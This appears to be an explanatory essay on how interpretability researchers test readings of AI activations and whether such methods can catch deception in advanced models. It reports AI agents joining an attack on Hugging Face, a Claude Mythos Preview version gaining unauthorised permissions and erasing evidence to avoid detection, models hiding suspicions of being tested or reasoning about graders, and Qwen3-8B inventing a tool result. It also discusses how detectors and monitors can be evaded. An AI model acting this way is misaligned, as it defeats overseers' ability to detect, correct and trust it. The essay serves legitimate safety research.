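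The agreed scope excluded some questions about motives, including how the behavior had arisen in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR also had no access to the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. The investigators therefore couldn't compare the agent's stated reasons with its activations, or test whether it would still join the attack if they removed a sentence about helping other agents.

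## How can anyone check that a reading of the record is right?

A programmer who doubts an explanation of the leg-counting program can check it against the source code. Nobody wrote the steps that a trained network follows, so a researcher who finds "Texas" or "fake" in a record of its activations has no written description to check that reading against.

Researchers test a reading by checking what else would have to be true if it were right. A wrong reading can pass any of their four main tests. From weakest to strongest, these are whether the reading holds on new inputs, whether changing the part of the network named in the reading has the predicted effect, whether the proposed mechanism can produce the behavior by itself, and whether the same method finds the correct mechanism in a network where researchers already know it.

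### New inputs

A feature labeled "Texas" should be active on texts about Texas that the person who chose the label never saw, and inactive on other texts. Suppose it is active on 90% of texts about Texas and 5% of other texts. If one text in a thousand is about Texas, then in a random sample of 100,000 texts the feature will be active on roughly 90 texts about Texas and 5,000 about something else. The label then fits less than 2% of the texts that activate the feature. Researchers who read only the texts with the strongest activations may never notice the ones that aren't about Texas.

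Probes work in the opposite direction, from activations to a property, and they need new inputs for the same reason. To trace how models work out the results of short Python programs, Chen and colleagues built 24,300 programs of six kinds. Their probe could choose any of the ten digits or "none", so it didn't have to pick a digit in early layers that contained no answer. In 74.2% of cases, the probe found the right digit no later than the model's remaining layers could produce it from the same activations. Often the probe could read the answer long before the model could use it, which is the main reason to distrust a probe. In some of the other cases, the probe may have missed an answer that the model could already use, though a few of these were probably lucky guesses, since there are only ten digits.

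A probe can also succeed because the probe itself has learned the task. A common check is to train the same kind of probe on meaningless labels, for instance by randomly assigning each word in the vocabulary to one of two groups. If the probe learns these labels almost as well as the real ones, its success on the real ones is weak evidence about the network.

### Changing the named part

An intervention can show whether the network uses what the researcher has found. It is most convincing when the researcher correctly predicts a particular new answer. Almost any damage could stop a model from answering "Austin", but few changes would make it answer "Sacramento" instead. The Jacobian lens swaps on two-step questions are convincing for the same reason.

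Removing a part is less informative, partly because the researcher has to replace its activation with some number, usually zero or the part's average. If a neuron's activation is always between 2 and 4, the rest of the network has never received a zero from it. If the activation is 0 on half of all inputs and 10 on the other half, the average is 5, which also never occurs. In either case, the output may change just because the network never received that value in training.

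Swapping in values from a real run is safer, but it can still create a combination that never occurs. Suppose neuron 1 distinguishes texts about cats from texts about dogs but has no effect on the output, while neuron 2 could affect the output but is always 0. A researcher who thinks that both neurons store the animal swaps the average of the two, which is 0.5 for the cat text and −0.5 for the dog text. To make this change, the intervention subtracts 1 from each neuron:

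| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat text | 1 | 0 |
| Dog text | −1 | 0 |
| Cat text after the swap | 0 | −1 |

Neuron 2 is now active for the first time, so the output changes, perhaps just as the researcher predicted. But in normal runs, neither neuron influenced which animal the network wrote about. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) lists such "interpretability illusions" among the known problems with causal tests, though other researchers have disputed some of these criticisms.

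### The mechanism by itself

Some explanations attribute a network's behavior to a circuit, which is a set of the network's parts. To test such an explanation, a researcher can replace everything outside the circuit with fixed values. If the explanation is right, the outputs should stay the same. Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition did well on a similar test, since formulas could replace most of the neurons. The local replacement model behind an attribution graph also matches the original network, but only because its error terms guarantee a match.

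Most researchers compare a circuit with the network on a sample of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, investigated how much this leaves out. They started with a complete image network and removed one part at a time, leaving a part out if the outputs on sample images stayed close enough to the original ones. Then they asked whether the resulting circuit also matched the network on every slightly altered version of those images:

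```
for every z within ε of x:   |circuit(z) − network(z)| ≤ δ
```

Here x is a sample image, z is an altered version, ε is the largest alteration the team allows, and δ is the largest acceptable difference in output. Nobody can try every z, so the team connected the circuit and the network to a shared input and gave the combination to a verifier, a program that can prove statements about all inputs in a region. They also built a second set of circuits using the verifier at every step, which guaranteed that these circuits would pass.

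| Images | Circuits from sample tests that passed | Time per circuit, sample tests | Time per circuit, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 0.23 seconds | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 0.31 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 0.11 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Views from a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes |

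The verified circuits were only slightly larger. For the photographs, they averaged about 19 parts instead of 16, so the sample tests had probably removed a few parts that mattered.

The fixed values outside the circuit were a further weakness. When Hadad and colleagues replaced these values with ones the rest of the network could produce, only 38% to 58% of the circuits they had found using zeros still matched the network, as did 33% to 63% of those found using averages.

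A circuit fails this standard if it goes wrong on even one altered image out of infinitely many, so some of the failed circuits may accurately describe what the network nearly always does. The guarantee also covers only images close to the chosen ones, and current verifiers can't handle anything close to a large language model.

### Networks with a known answer

So far, researchers have judged a reading by its consequences. If they already know how a system works, they can compare the reading with the truth, as Jonas and Kording did with the 6502 microprocessor and as auditors did with a model trained to have a hidden objective.

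A very small example from Hadad and colleagues shows how a reasonable method can fail. The network has two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and six parts:

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| 1 | B |
| 2 and 3 | A |
| 4 and 5 | 1 if A and B differ, otherwise 0 |
| 6 | always 0 |

The output is 1 if an odd number of parts have the value 1. Parts 2 and 3 always cancel, as do parts 4 and 5, so the output is B, and part 1 could produce it alone. But a method that removes one part at a time can remove only part 6. Removing part 2, for example, leaves part 3 uncancelled, so the output is wrong whenever A is 1. The method therefore keeps the other five parts, whatever order it tries them in, and a reader would naturally conclude that A matters.

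Success on a hand-built network like this wouldn't prove much about a trained one. People who build a network by hand tend to store each variable separately, whereas training spreads features across many neurons. A method that works only when variables are stored separately can get a perfect score on the hand-built network and still fail on a trained one.

### More than one right answer

The six-part network also has more than one correct explanation. Of the 64 possible subsets of its parts, 16 reproduce the output exactly. Part 1 does so alone by copying B, while parts 2 and 4 do so together by combining A with whether A and B differ. These are different algorithms, but no test of the circuits' outputs can tell them apart, because both are right for every input.

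In 2025, Méloux and colleagues reported the same problem in small neural networks, and Sutter and colleagues build on their work. Many different circuits reproduced a network's behavior, and several different algorithms passed the same intervention test perfectly. A single algorithm could also fit equally well in several places in the network. Researchers call this non-identifiability, meaning that the evidence doesn't single out one explanation. The dispute over the clock and pizza accounts of modular addition may be an example.

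Philosophers have faced a similar problem in interpreting people. Chalmers contrasts two versions of it. Lewis's interpreter works out a person's beliefs from all the physical facts, while the interpreter in Donald Davidson's earlier version can use only the person's behavior. The results on small networks suggest that even all the physical facts may fit more than one interpretation, unless the interpreter also has a rule for choosing between them.

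More tests can narrow the choice of explanation. In the complete six-part network, disabling part 1 makes the output 0 whatever the inputs are. Someone who had explained the network by parts 2 and 4 alone would have expected no change, and an explanation based on part 1 alone would likewise miss the effect of disabling part 2. Both explanations are right about what their parts can do, but they leave out how the complete network responds when a part is disabled. How much this matters depends on the purpose, since any of the 16 explanations is enough to predict the intact network's output.

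### When the mapping does the work

Some intervention tests begin with an algorithm and look for it in the network. In the sentence about Mary and John, the person who isn't giving the drink should receive it. One algorithm for this task uses a single variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. Changing that variable should switch the answer to the other name.

To find the variable in a network, a researcher needs a mapping, usually written φ, that turns a layer's activations into a new list of numbers, some of which should represent the variable. The test then uses two sentences:

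```
1. Run both sentences and compute φ(activations) for each.
2. Copy the variable's numbers from the second list into the first.
3. Convert the first list back into activations with φ⁻¹.
4. Let the network finish, and compare its answer with the algorithm's.
```

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of trials in which the two answers agree. Training adjusts φ to maximize this accuracy. Researchers have usually taken an accuracy of 100% as strong evidence that the network implements the algorithm, a relationship they call causal abstraction.

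Sutter and colleagues tried the test on networks that couldn't implement the algorithm. They used Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million weights, including untrained versions with random weights. When φ was itself a neural network with several layers, the test reached 100% on untrained models of every size. It also found the algorithm, though less accurately, in the two smallest trained models, which hadn't learned to do the task. The largest model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer φ gave nearly perfect results from the start of training onward.

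They also proved that, under five assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it if φ may be arbitrarily complex. The two important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that for any desired output, each layer has some activations that lead to it. The first lets φ identify the input from the activations and therefore encode whatever the algorithm would compute. The second lets φ⁻¹ supply activations that make the remaining layers give the required answer. The network therefore only has to preserve the input and produce the right output, because the mapping can compute the algorithm's intermediate steps.

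Secret codes have the same problem. Anyone can decode a ten-letter message as any ten-letter text if they can choose a separate shift for each letter. The shifts then determine what the decoded text says, and only its length comes from the message.

Sutter and colleagues don't conclude that causal tests are useless. When they trained the mapping φ on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, its accuracy was low. It had worked on new sentences only when the names were familiar. Trying new names was a weaker test than the intervention test, but it revealed this limitation, which the intervention test had not.

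The problem also doesn't arise if φ must be linear, meaning roughly that it can only add up fixed multiples of the activations. With a linear φ, accuracy on the largest model rose as the model learned the task, but it was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear mapping may account for some of the result. The restriction is hard to justify, though, because there is growing evidence that networks encode some information nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no general rule for how complex a mapping should be and recommend deciding case by case.

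Most of the interventions described earlier are fairly safe from this problem. The "Texas" and "spider" experiments added or removed fixed directions, and nobody had trained those directions to produce "Sacramento" or "6". Methods that use a language model to describe activations in sentences are more vulnerable, because a language model is an extremely complex mapping that can write a plausible description using very little information from the activations. An obvious control is to give such a method activations from an untrained network and see whether it still describes thoughts.

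### How hard the search can be

Even when people agree on a test, someone still has to find an explanation that passes it. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham studied how much computation this could take. One problem they analyzed is to find a circuit, with no more than a set number of neurons, that gives the same output as the full network on one input, or to show that none exists. A network with 300 neurons has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible circuits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

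Checking a proposed circuit takes only one run, but finding one is NP-complete. This means that a method guaranteed to find one quickly in every case would also quickly solve many famous problems for which no fast method is known. If the circuit has to match the network on all possible inputs, even checking a proposal is hard, and the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder still. The difficulty remains even if the network is shallow. Assuming the field's standard conjectures, no fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one. The proofs are about multilayer perceptrons, which transformers contain, so the results also apply to searches for circuits of neurons in language models.

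Some questions are easier to answer. A researcher can quickly find neurons that are active for one set of inputs and inactive for another, which fits that evidence's low rank in the order of tests. Finding what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit is also fast. The researcher puts the neurons in any order and keeps only the first k. The circuit works when all the neurons are kept and fails when none are, so for some k it works with the first k neurons and fails with the first k − 1. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a k among a million neurons in about 20 tests. The resulting circuit works and needs its last neuron, though many of the others may be superfluous.

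Adolfi and colleagues think this helps explain why automated methods give mixed results. One popular method removes parts one at a time as long as the behavior barely changes. It runs too fast to solve the hard problem in general, so it probably finds quasi-minimal circuits. These can look convincing on the test inputs but still contain unnecessary parts or fail on other inputs.

### What the halting problem implies

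People sometimes cite a more famous limit. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose someone claimed to have written such a program, called `halts`. Then this function would defeat it:

```
def contrary():
    if halts(contrary):
        while True:
            pass
```

If `halts` returns true, the function runs forever, and if it returns false, the function stops, so `halts` is wrong either way. Rice's theorem later extended this result to almost any question about what a program computes, such as whether it ever outputs the number 8.

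Both theorems rule out a single method that works for every program. They don't prevent anyone from understanding a particular program, and programmers routinely prove that particular programs stop. A forward pass always stops because it has a fixed number of layers. Llama 3.1 405B has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle someone could answer any question about its next-token scores by trying every input. The number of inputs has about 670,000 digits, so the practical obstacle is the amount of computation, which Adolfi and colleagues' results address and Turing's do not.

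The halting problem is more relevant to an agent that keeps writing notes and reading them back. With unlimited storage, such an agent could in principle carry out any computation, and no general method could predict for every such agent whether it will ever take a given action. Real storage is limited, but the limit doesn't help much because there are still too many possible states to check.

A record covers a run that has already happened, so an investigator can look up whether a certain activation occurred, however unpredictable the run was. The remaining difficulty is working out what the activation meant, and Turing's proof has no bearing on that.

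### Hard in the worst case

A problem that is hard in the worst case can still be manageable in most cases people care about. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a 1992 proof by Blum and Rivest that training can be NP-complete even for a network with two hidden neurons and one output neuron. Yet engineers now train networks with hundreds of billions of weights. Gradient descent finds good weights, though not the best possible ones, and the worst cases in the proof evidently aren't typical of language or photographs.

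Explaining networks might turn out the same way. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a structure that makes circuits easier to find, but they think the evidence so far is against it. Engineers can also measure a network's errors on new data to see whether an imperfect solution is good enough. Interpreters have no such test, and an imperfect explanation can look complete.

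Even so, Adolfi and colleagues say their results "should not paralyze" efforts to interpret networks. Programmers have spent decades improving general-purpose solvers, and several of the hard problems can be translated into a form these solvers can handle. Hadad and colleagues used one to look for the smallest circuits. They first searched for small groups of parts where every working circuit must include at least one part from each group. For example, if every working circuit needs part 1, and also needs part 4 or part 7, then none can have fewer than two parts. The solver finds the smallest selection of parts that meets all these requirements, and no working circuit can be smaller than that. In some runs on small image networks, the one-at-a-time method had already found a circuit of exactly that size, which meant it had found a smallest possible circuit.

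Many investigations don't need the smallest circuit. Someone who wants to know which neurons are enough to produce a harmful answer can use a list that includes some unnecessary ones. It is harder to be sure that no backup will take over when an engineer disables part of the network, because that requires testing combinations of neurons. For 20 suspected neurons and one input, there are about a million combinations, which a computer could test on a small network. For 300, there are again about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

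## Would this kind of analysis work on a system of human-level intelligence?

Someone who records the computation of an advanced AI system could have any of three aims:

| Aim | Example of a question | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the whole system | How does it reason? | Predicting its behavior in any situation, or writing an equivalent program by hand |
| Explain one decision | Why did it delete this file? | Finding the steps that led to the decision, and showing that changing them changes it |
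| Detect one kind of thought | Does it believe this is a test? | Finding the thought when it is there, with few false alarms |

An analysis can detect a problem in a system's reasoning without explaining its cause, and it can explain one piece of reasoning without a complete theory of how the system works.

As of late 2026, AI models match or exceed people on many tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, so the question is no longer entirely hypothetical. Companies already use some of these methods on such models before releasing them. But the models still lack some human abilities, and the methods could be less useful on later systems with different designs.

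### Better access than neuroscientists have

Researchers can see far more of a network than anyone can see of a brain. *The Story So Far*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that someone with access to the computer running an AI can see its simulated neurons, the connections between them, and which neurons are active when it answers a question. Researchers can also run the same input a thousand times and change a different activation each time. This advantage remains when a network becomes more intelligent, because its developer can still record and repeat every forward pass.

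Better access to a system's computation may not be enough to explain it. A commenter with experience in neuroscience, writing under Neel Nanda's 2025 post *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, thinks neuroscience's basic problems would remain even with easy access to neural activity and unlimited experiments, though many interpretability researchers seem to assume otherwise. Jonas and Kording's microprocessor study supports the commenter's view, because complete access to the chip didn't lead to an explanation of it. Access is most useful to someone with a specific claim to test, and researchers more often have one when they want to explain one decision or detect one kind of thought than when they want to explain a whole system.

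The methods have also moved quickly from toy networks to commercial models. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues published their explanation of a one-layer network that adds numbers. Two years later, Anthropic was tracing individual answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and by 2026 it was reading the internal activity of its newest models before release. But the newer results mostly explain single answers or detect particular thoughts. In a 2023 debate, *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, the researcher Lucius Bushnaq said the addition network was the only one he could think of that somebody had probably explained correctly. Nobody has since produced a comparable explanation of a whole language model.

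Explaining one decision may require only a small part of the record. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give an example in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A small Llama model claimed that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, had recorded which texts most strongly activated each part of the model and had trained another AI to summarize those texts in English. At the word "bigger", some of the most strongly activated parts had summaries about the September 11 attacks, dates or Bible verses. As a date or a verse number, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed these activations, the model gave the right answer.

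Yudkowsky applauded the Transluce demonstration, but he and Soares point out that the same bug would have been trivial to fix in a five-line Python program. They compare today's models with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, whose engineers could have fully explained what every number in it meant. They estimate that people understand current AI less than a thousandth as well, though they admit that they didn't calculate the figure. Their comparison is about explaining a whole system. As an explanation of one decision, the demonstration did well, since suppressing the identified activations corrected the answer.

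### Audits that found more than the output

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The team compared what the model wrote with descriptions of its activations from natural-language autoencoders, and found cases where the model believed it was in a test but didn't say so. In one blackmail test, a description of the model's activations mentioned a suspicion that the scenario was a test, but the model never mentioned it in its writing.

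Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this suspicion even in tests where the model almost never mentioned it, but the signs appeared in less than 1% of real conversations with users. CalcSnippets' *Natural Language Autoencoders Are the Kind of Interpretability Breakthrough*, a secondhand summary, gives Anthropic's figures as 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and 16% on a test involving destructive code.

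The low rate in real conversations is an important control, because a method that tended to invent suspicions should have produced them there too. It is harder to rule out that the descriptions reflect how artificial the tests look, rather than a belief that influenced the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods but present them as case studies.

They also used a benchmark with a known answer, in which AI agents had to investigate a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Agents with natural-language autoencoders outperformed the comparison agents, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. The Jacobian lens has produced similar evidence. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick" when applied to a model trained to write malicious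 code. However, misbehavior that comes from special training may be easier to detect than a tendency that arises on its own.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) summarizes two more cases. During Claude Opus 4.8's training, researchers found signs that the model was reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor its output mentioned grading. In the other case, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain permissions it didn't have, then removed the evidence. Descriptions of its activations referred to the cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection and to parts of the exploit as deliberately made to look harmless.

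In the Mythos case, the internal evidence mainly added a motive to actions investigators already knew about. A person, or a language model trained to describe activations, might have guessed this motive from the actions alone. To explain the decision more firmly, researchers would have to change the activity that represents the motive and see whether the cleanup stops.

### What to do after an alarm

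Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that audits like these would be enough for a much more capable system. In *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, they argue that today's models probably have fairly basic thoughts, and that as an AI gets smarter, more and more of its thoughts will be incomprehensible to people.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, Bushnaq's opponent in the 2023 debate, described a study of AlphaZero, a program that plays chess far better than people do. The researchers could tell when AlphaZero had learned familiar ideas, such as whether it could take the queen, but they didn't discover any new ones. Schut and colleagues soon extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters, as they report in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). Unfamiliar ideas still make it hard to explain a whole system, and even some single decisions. They should matter less for detecting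 a thought like "this is a test", which people can already put into words.

More capable models may be able to report more of the information they have when asked directly, though they may still not do so. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B, a small model, to judge when a book was written, how old a blogger was, and what an essay writer's native language was. It nearly always did better when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the original text, so it had information that it couldn't report when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so internal evidence has less to add on these questions.

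Yudkowsky and Soares also object that engineers wouldn't know from an alarm what to do next. Suppose a detector shows that an AI is thinking about deceiving its operators. If engineers train the AI until the detector stops going off, they may only teach it to hide the thought. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the underlying problem to persist, because subverting its operators would still help the AI satisfy preferences that differ from theirs.

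This objection to relying on detection applies even if the detector works perfectly. Engineers could respond to an alarm by holding back the model and looking for the cause, without training against the detector. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that companies would stop. An explanation of the decision would help more than the alarm alone, because it could show engineers what to correct.

In Anthropic's work on the Jacobian lens, researchers tried to change a model's thoughts by training it to state certain ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better even in conversations without interruptions, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. Removing the patterns that correspond to these words undid most of the improvement, which is good evidence that they helped cause it. Training a model on what it says can therefore change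 what appears in the lens, so developers who use the lens to warn of problems will have to check that training hasn't changed the readings without changing the model's aims.

Yudkowsky and Soares think interpretability is helpful but not a solution. They once told a major foundation that it should spend a billion dollars on the field if it could find a way to.

### Would an explanation fit in anyone's head?

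*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, AI Frontiers, 2025) argues more broadly against working upward from neurons and circuits. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracing every molecule, and few psychologists explain behavior by adding up the contributions of individual neurons. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might take up a kilobyte, or about a paragraph, which is at least a billion times smaller. If such a short explanation captured everything, engineers could probably have made the model far smaller. An explanation that leaves out unusual cases is easier to find, but dangerous behavior often occurs in those cases.

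They also criticize the field's record. In a study of the language model BERT, one neuron seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished in a different set of texts. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of the 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla involved in one task, and those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

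The argument about size, which resembles Lillicrap and Kording's argument about compression, is a strong reason to doubt that a whole system can be explained. It is a weaker reason to doubt that one decision can be explained, since a decision may depend on only a small part of what the model has learned. Some decisions could still have no short explanation. Hendrycks and Hiscott give the example of a driver who chooses between two similar parking spots because of countless small influences and can't say why.

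Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves favor a form of detection. They recommend looking for meaningful patterns of activity across many neurons, then strengthening or suppressing them. Natural-language autoencoders are arguably closer to this approach than to circuit tracing, since they describe a whole vector at once. Hendrycks and Hiscott's verdict that the returns from interpretability are "roughly nonexistent" also came a year before Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6.

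In *If we already understood the brain, would we even know it?* (2018), Tal Yarkoni supposes that neuroscientists have 0.1% of the knowledge they need. That knowledge would have to grow by about 3.5% a year to be complete within 200 years, which he finds plausible. But no one person could hold all of it. Neuroscientists would keep asking questions that their field had already answered, and would still say that nobody understood the brain.

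Some questions may have no answer of the kind people want. Yarkoni's example is the default mode network, a set of brain regions that become more active when people can think about whatever they like. Researchers have linked it to remembering one's own life and imagining the future, but many still want to know its core function. Yarkoni doubts that it has one, because the name may cover many separate mechanisms. Similarly, an engineer who looks for the part of an AI that produces deception could find that no single part does.

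Someone with a specific question may not need to hold the whole explanation in their head, just as a library user can look up only the pages they need. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post by the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao, argues that to be certain of an answer, a person would also have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the system changes it. An investigator can get strong evidence about one decision by rerunning it and testing the explanation, but not certainty.

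### The case for full understanding

Bushnaq thinks that a simpler description of the whole network exists and that researchers have been looking at the wrong units. He imagines trying to understand a laptop from a record of every transistor. It would be better to find a general way of translating the transistors' activity into program code than to ask which transistor belongs to the web browser. In the code, the browser and the operating system would be largely separate programs, made of functions that people can study one at a time. He expects a similar translation to work for neural networks.

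Bushnaq's main reason is that networks succeed on new inputs. A polynomial with 175 billion adjustable numbers, as many as GPT-3 has, could fit its training data but would fail on anything new, because it would be little more than a lookup table. Bushnaq argues that if a network has more weights than training examples and still succeeds on new data, its method must be simpler than its number of weights suggests. Segerie objected that a chess program might have memorized many endgames, as good players do, that follow no short rule. Bushnaq replied that researchers could treat such facts as a database and study how the rest of the network uses it.

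This argument is a good reason to look for a better description, but people might not be able to read one. A description a hundred times shorter than the weights of Llama 3.1 405B would still take up about eight gigabytes, as much as several thousand books. The model also doesn't clearly meet the argument's condition, because it trained on about 38 times as many tokens as it has weights.

Gao compares full understanding to using a debugger. Print statements give a programmer one small clue at a time, while a debugger can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. He also expects this understanding to be more useful for future AIs, because someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to fail.

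Gao sees progress since 2022, when researchers explained how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John. Their explanation used a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the MLPs. Gao's team has since trained new networks with much sparser connections, and can explain behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The team trained these networks to be readable, so the result doesn't explain any existing model. Gao also says that every current method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests his field can devise. He hopes better methods could lead to an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model.

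In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chris Olah, a pioneer of the field, compares the task to reverse engineering the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, without knowing anything about it. He points out that a task can be extremely difficult but still possible, as biologists have found in studying cells. Researchers might start by understanding small parts of a network and gradually build outward from them.

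### Using a detector that misses things

Nanda once had the same ambition. He now considers the field's most ambitious vision probably dead, writes Robert Wiblin in his introduction to an interview with Nanda for the careers organization 80,000 Hours. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains why Nanda's team moved to work it can test on current models. He drew on Anthropic's research into whether Claude Sonnet recognized when it was being tested, in which simple changes to the activations worked better than complex methods.

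His main doubt about detecting deception is that it is very hard to show that a network isn't reasoning deceptively. Researchers learn something important if they find deceptive reasoning, but if they find none, they may have missed it. Networks seem to contain many special-case rules alongside their clearer structure, and current tools leave part of the activity unexplained. An AI might also learn to organize its computation in a way the tools can't read.

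A commenter on his post suggested that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could get around this by running only the part they understood, which would leave out any deception in the rest. Another commenter replied that explanations so far had accounted for at most 20% to 50% of even the small pieces of models they covered. In a further reply, someone warned that combining many parts that each make sense on their own could produce unexpected behavior. The suggestion tries to solve a detection problem by explaining the whole system, which is the hardest of the three aims.

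Nanda still thinks imperfect detectors are worth having. He told 80,000 Hours that he had been won over by probes, which are simple and boring but work. He would run probes that need little compute on everything, and when one flags something, use checks that need more, such as having another model read the chain of thought.

Internal evidence can also catch what a reader of the text misses. Suppose a monitor reads all the text and misses 20% of deceptive runs, while a probe misses 40%. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 8% of deceptive runs escape both, so adding the weaker detector more than halves the number of missed cases. If the probe catches nothing that the monitor missed, 20% still escape. Nanda doesn't think tests of outward behavior are reliable enough by themselves either.

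### AI systems as readers of the record

No person could read a complete activation record, so researchers increasingly have AI systems do it. Bazzani and Mossing tested natural-language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in words, by giving Qwen3-8B tasks where the researchers could establish the truth. In one task, a broken tool prevented the model from looking up a result, and the researchers selected the cases where it invented one without admitting it. The descriptions included phrases such as "mock license records", which suggests that the model's activations contained some sign that the result was fake.

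Explaining a decision was harder. In another task, the model answered a multiple-choice question with a misleading mark pointing to a wrong option. When it made a mistake, the researchers removed the mark and asked again to see whether the mark had influenced the answer. A second model then tried to work this out from a description of the activations. Its accuracy improved early in the autoencoder's training, but neither longer training nor a better design raised it further. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a study in which such tools were no better than a transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behavior.

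This weakness is important because explaining why a model did something largely means knowing what it would have done under different conditions. In this task, rerunning the question without the mark showed that directly.

A description of an activation can contain false claims even if a second network can rebuild the activation from it, as *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also points out. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a related weakness on 40 conversations, using a scoring model to compare the true description of an activation with false ones. The true description scored better than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It scored better than fluent descriptions with one, two or four false claims only 56% to 64% of the time, while guessing would give 50%.

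Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims by having another language model reward true claims near the end of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. They measured the improvement on claims that a reader can check against the text, but an auditor most needs to trust claims that can't be checked this way.

Running an autoencoder on every token of a long transcript also takes too much compute. Averaging the activations over many tokens reduces this. It worked well for detecting invented results, which left signs throughout a passage, but it made a secret word harder to find because the word showed up mainly at one point. An auditor who wants to detect a brief thought may therefore have to average over fewer tokens, which takes more compute.

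Other AI readers start from a network's weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) summarizes a report by Takehi and colleagues on GPT-6 Astra. According to the report, Astra named the game that a small network had learned to play, and raised a language model's math score from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing 0.016% of the model's weights. Astra couldn't tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic (too eager to please), but it could when it also inspected their attention patterns.

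Ahmed tested the reading part of this skill in another model, Claude Opus 5.5. The test used image networks with about 125,000 weights, and Claude received every weight as text but had no tools. It did some impressive arithmetic, such as correctly working out that some networks had stopped training after about three updates. It also recognized networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of animal and vehicle photographs.

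Ahmed then changed the order of one network's outputs. Claude still found which outputs belonged together, but it named them in the usual CIFAR-10 order, and all nine pairs of classes it interpreted were wrong. It also mistook a network trained on satellite images for one trained on animal photographs, with 70% confidence, and labeled the output for trees "frog". Most of the tests ran only once, and a model with tools might do better. Still, a reader that fills gaps with familiar patterns is likely to be least reliable on an unfamiliar system, where an explanation of the whole system would be most valuable.

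A more capable AI reader is harder to trust. Yudkowsky and Soares expect weak AIs to struggle to read another AI's thoughts, and they think an AI smart enough to succeed would itself be dangerous. The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face already raised a version of this problem, because GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and some of the agents were copies of it. Both parts of a natural-language autoencoder are also adapted copies of the model it reads, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes. A tendency to conceal something might survive in the copies, although their training rewards them for including whatever helps to rebuild the activation.

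How much people must trust the reader depends on what it has to establish. The hardness results imply that finding the neurons responsible for one answer can take an enormous search, but checking a proposed set on that input takes a single run of the network. So an untrusted AI can do the search, and a simple program can check the result. For an explanation of a whole system, even the check may be infeasible, so people would have to take more of it on trust. If the reader reports that it found no deception, people have nothing to check. They can only measure how often it finds deception that researchers have planted, and hope that real deception looks similar.
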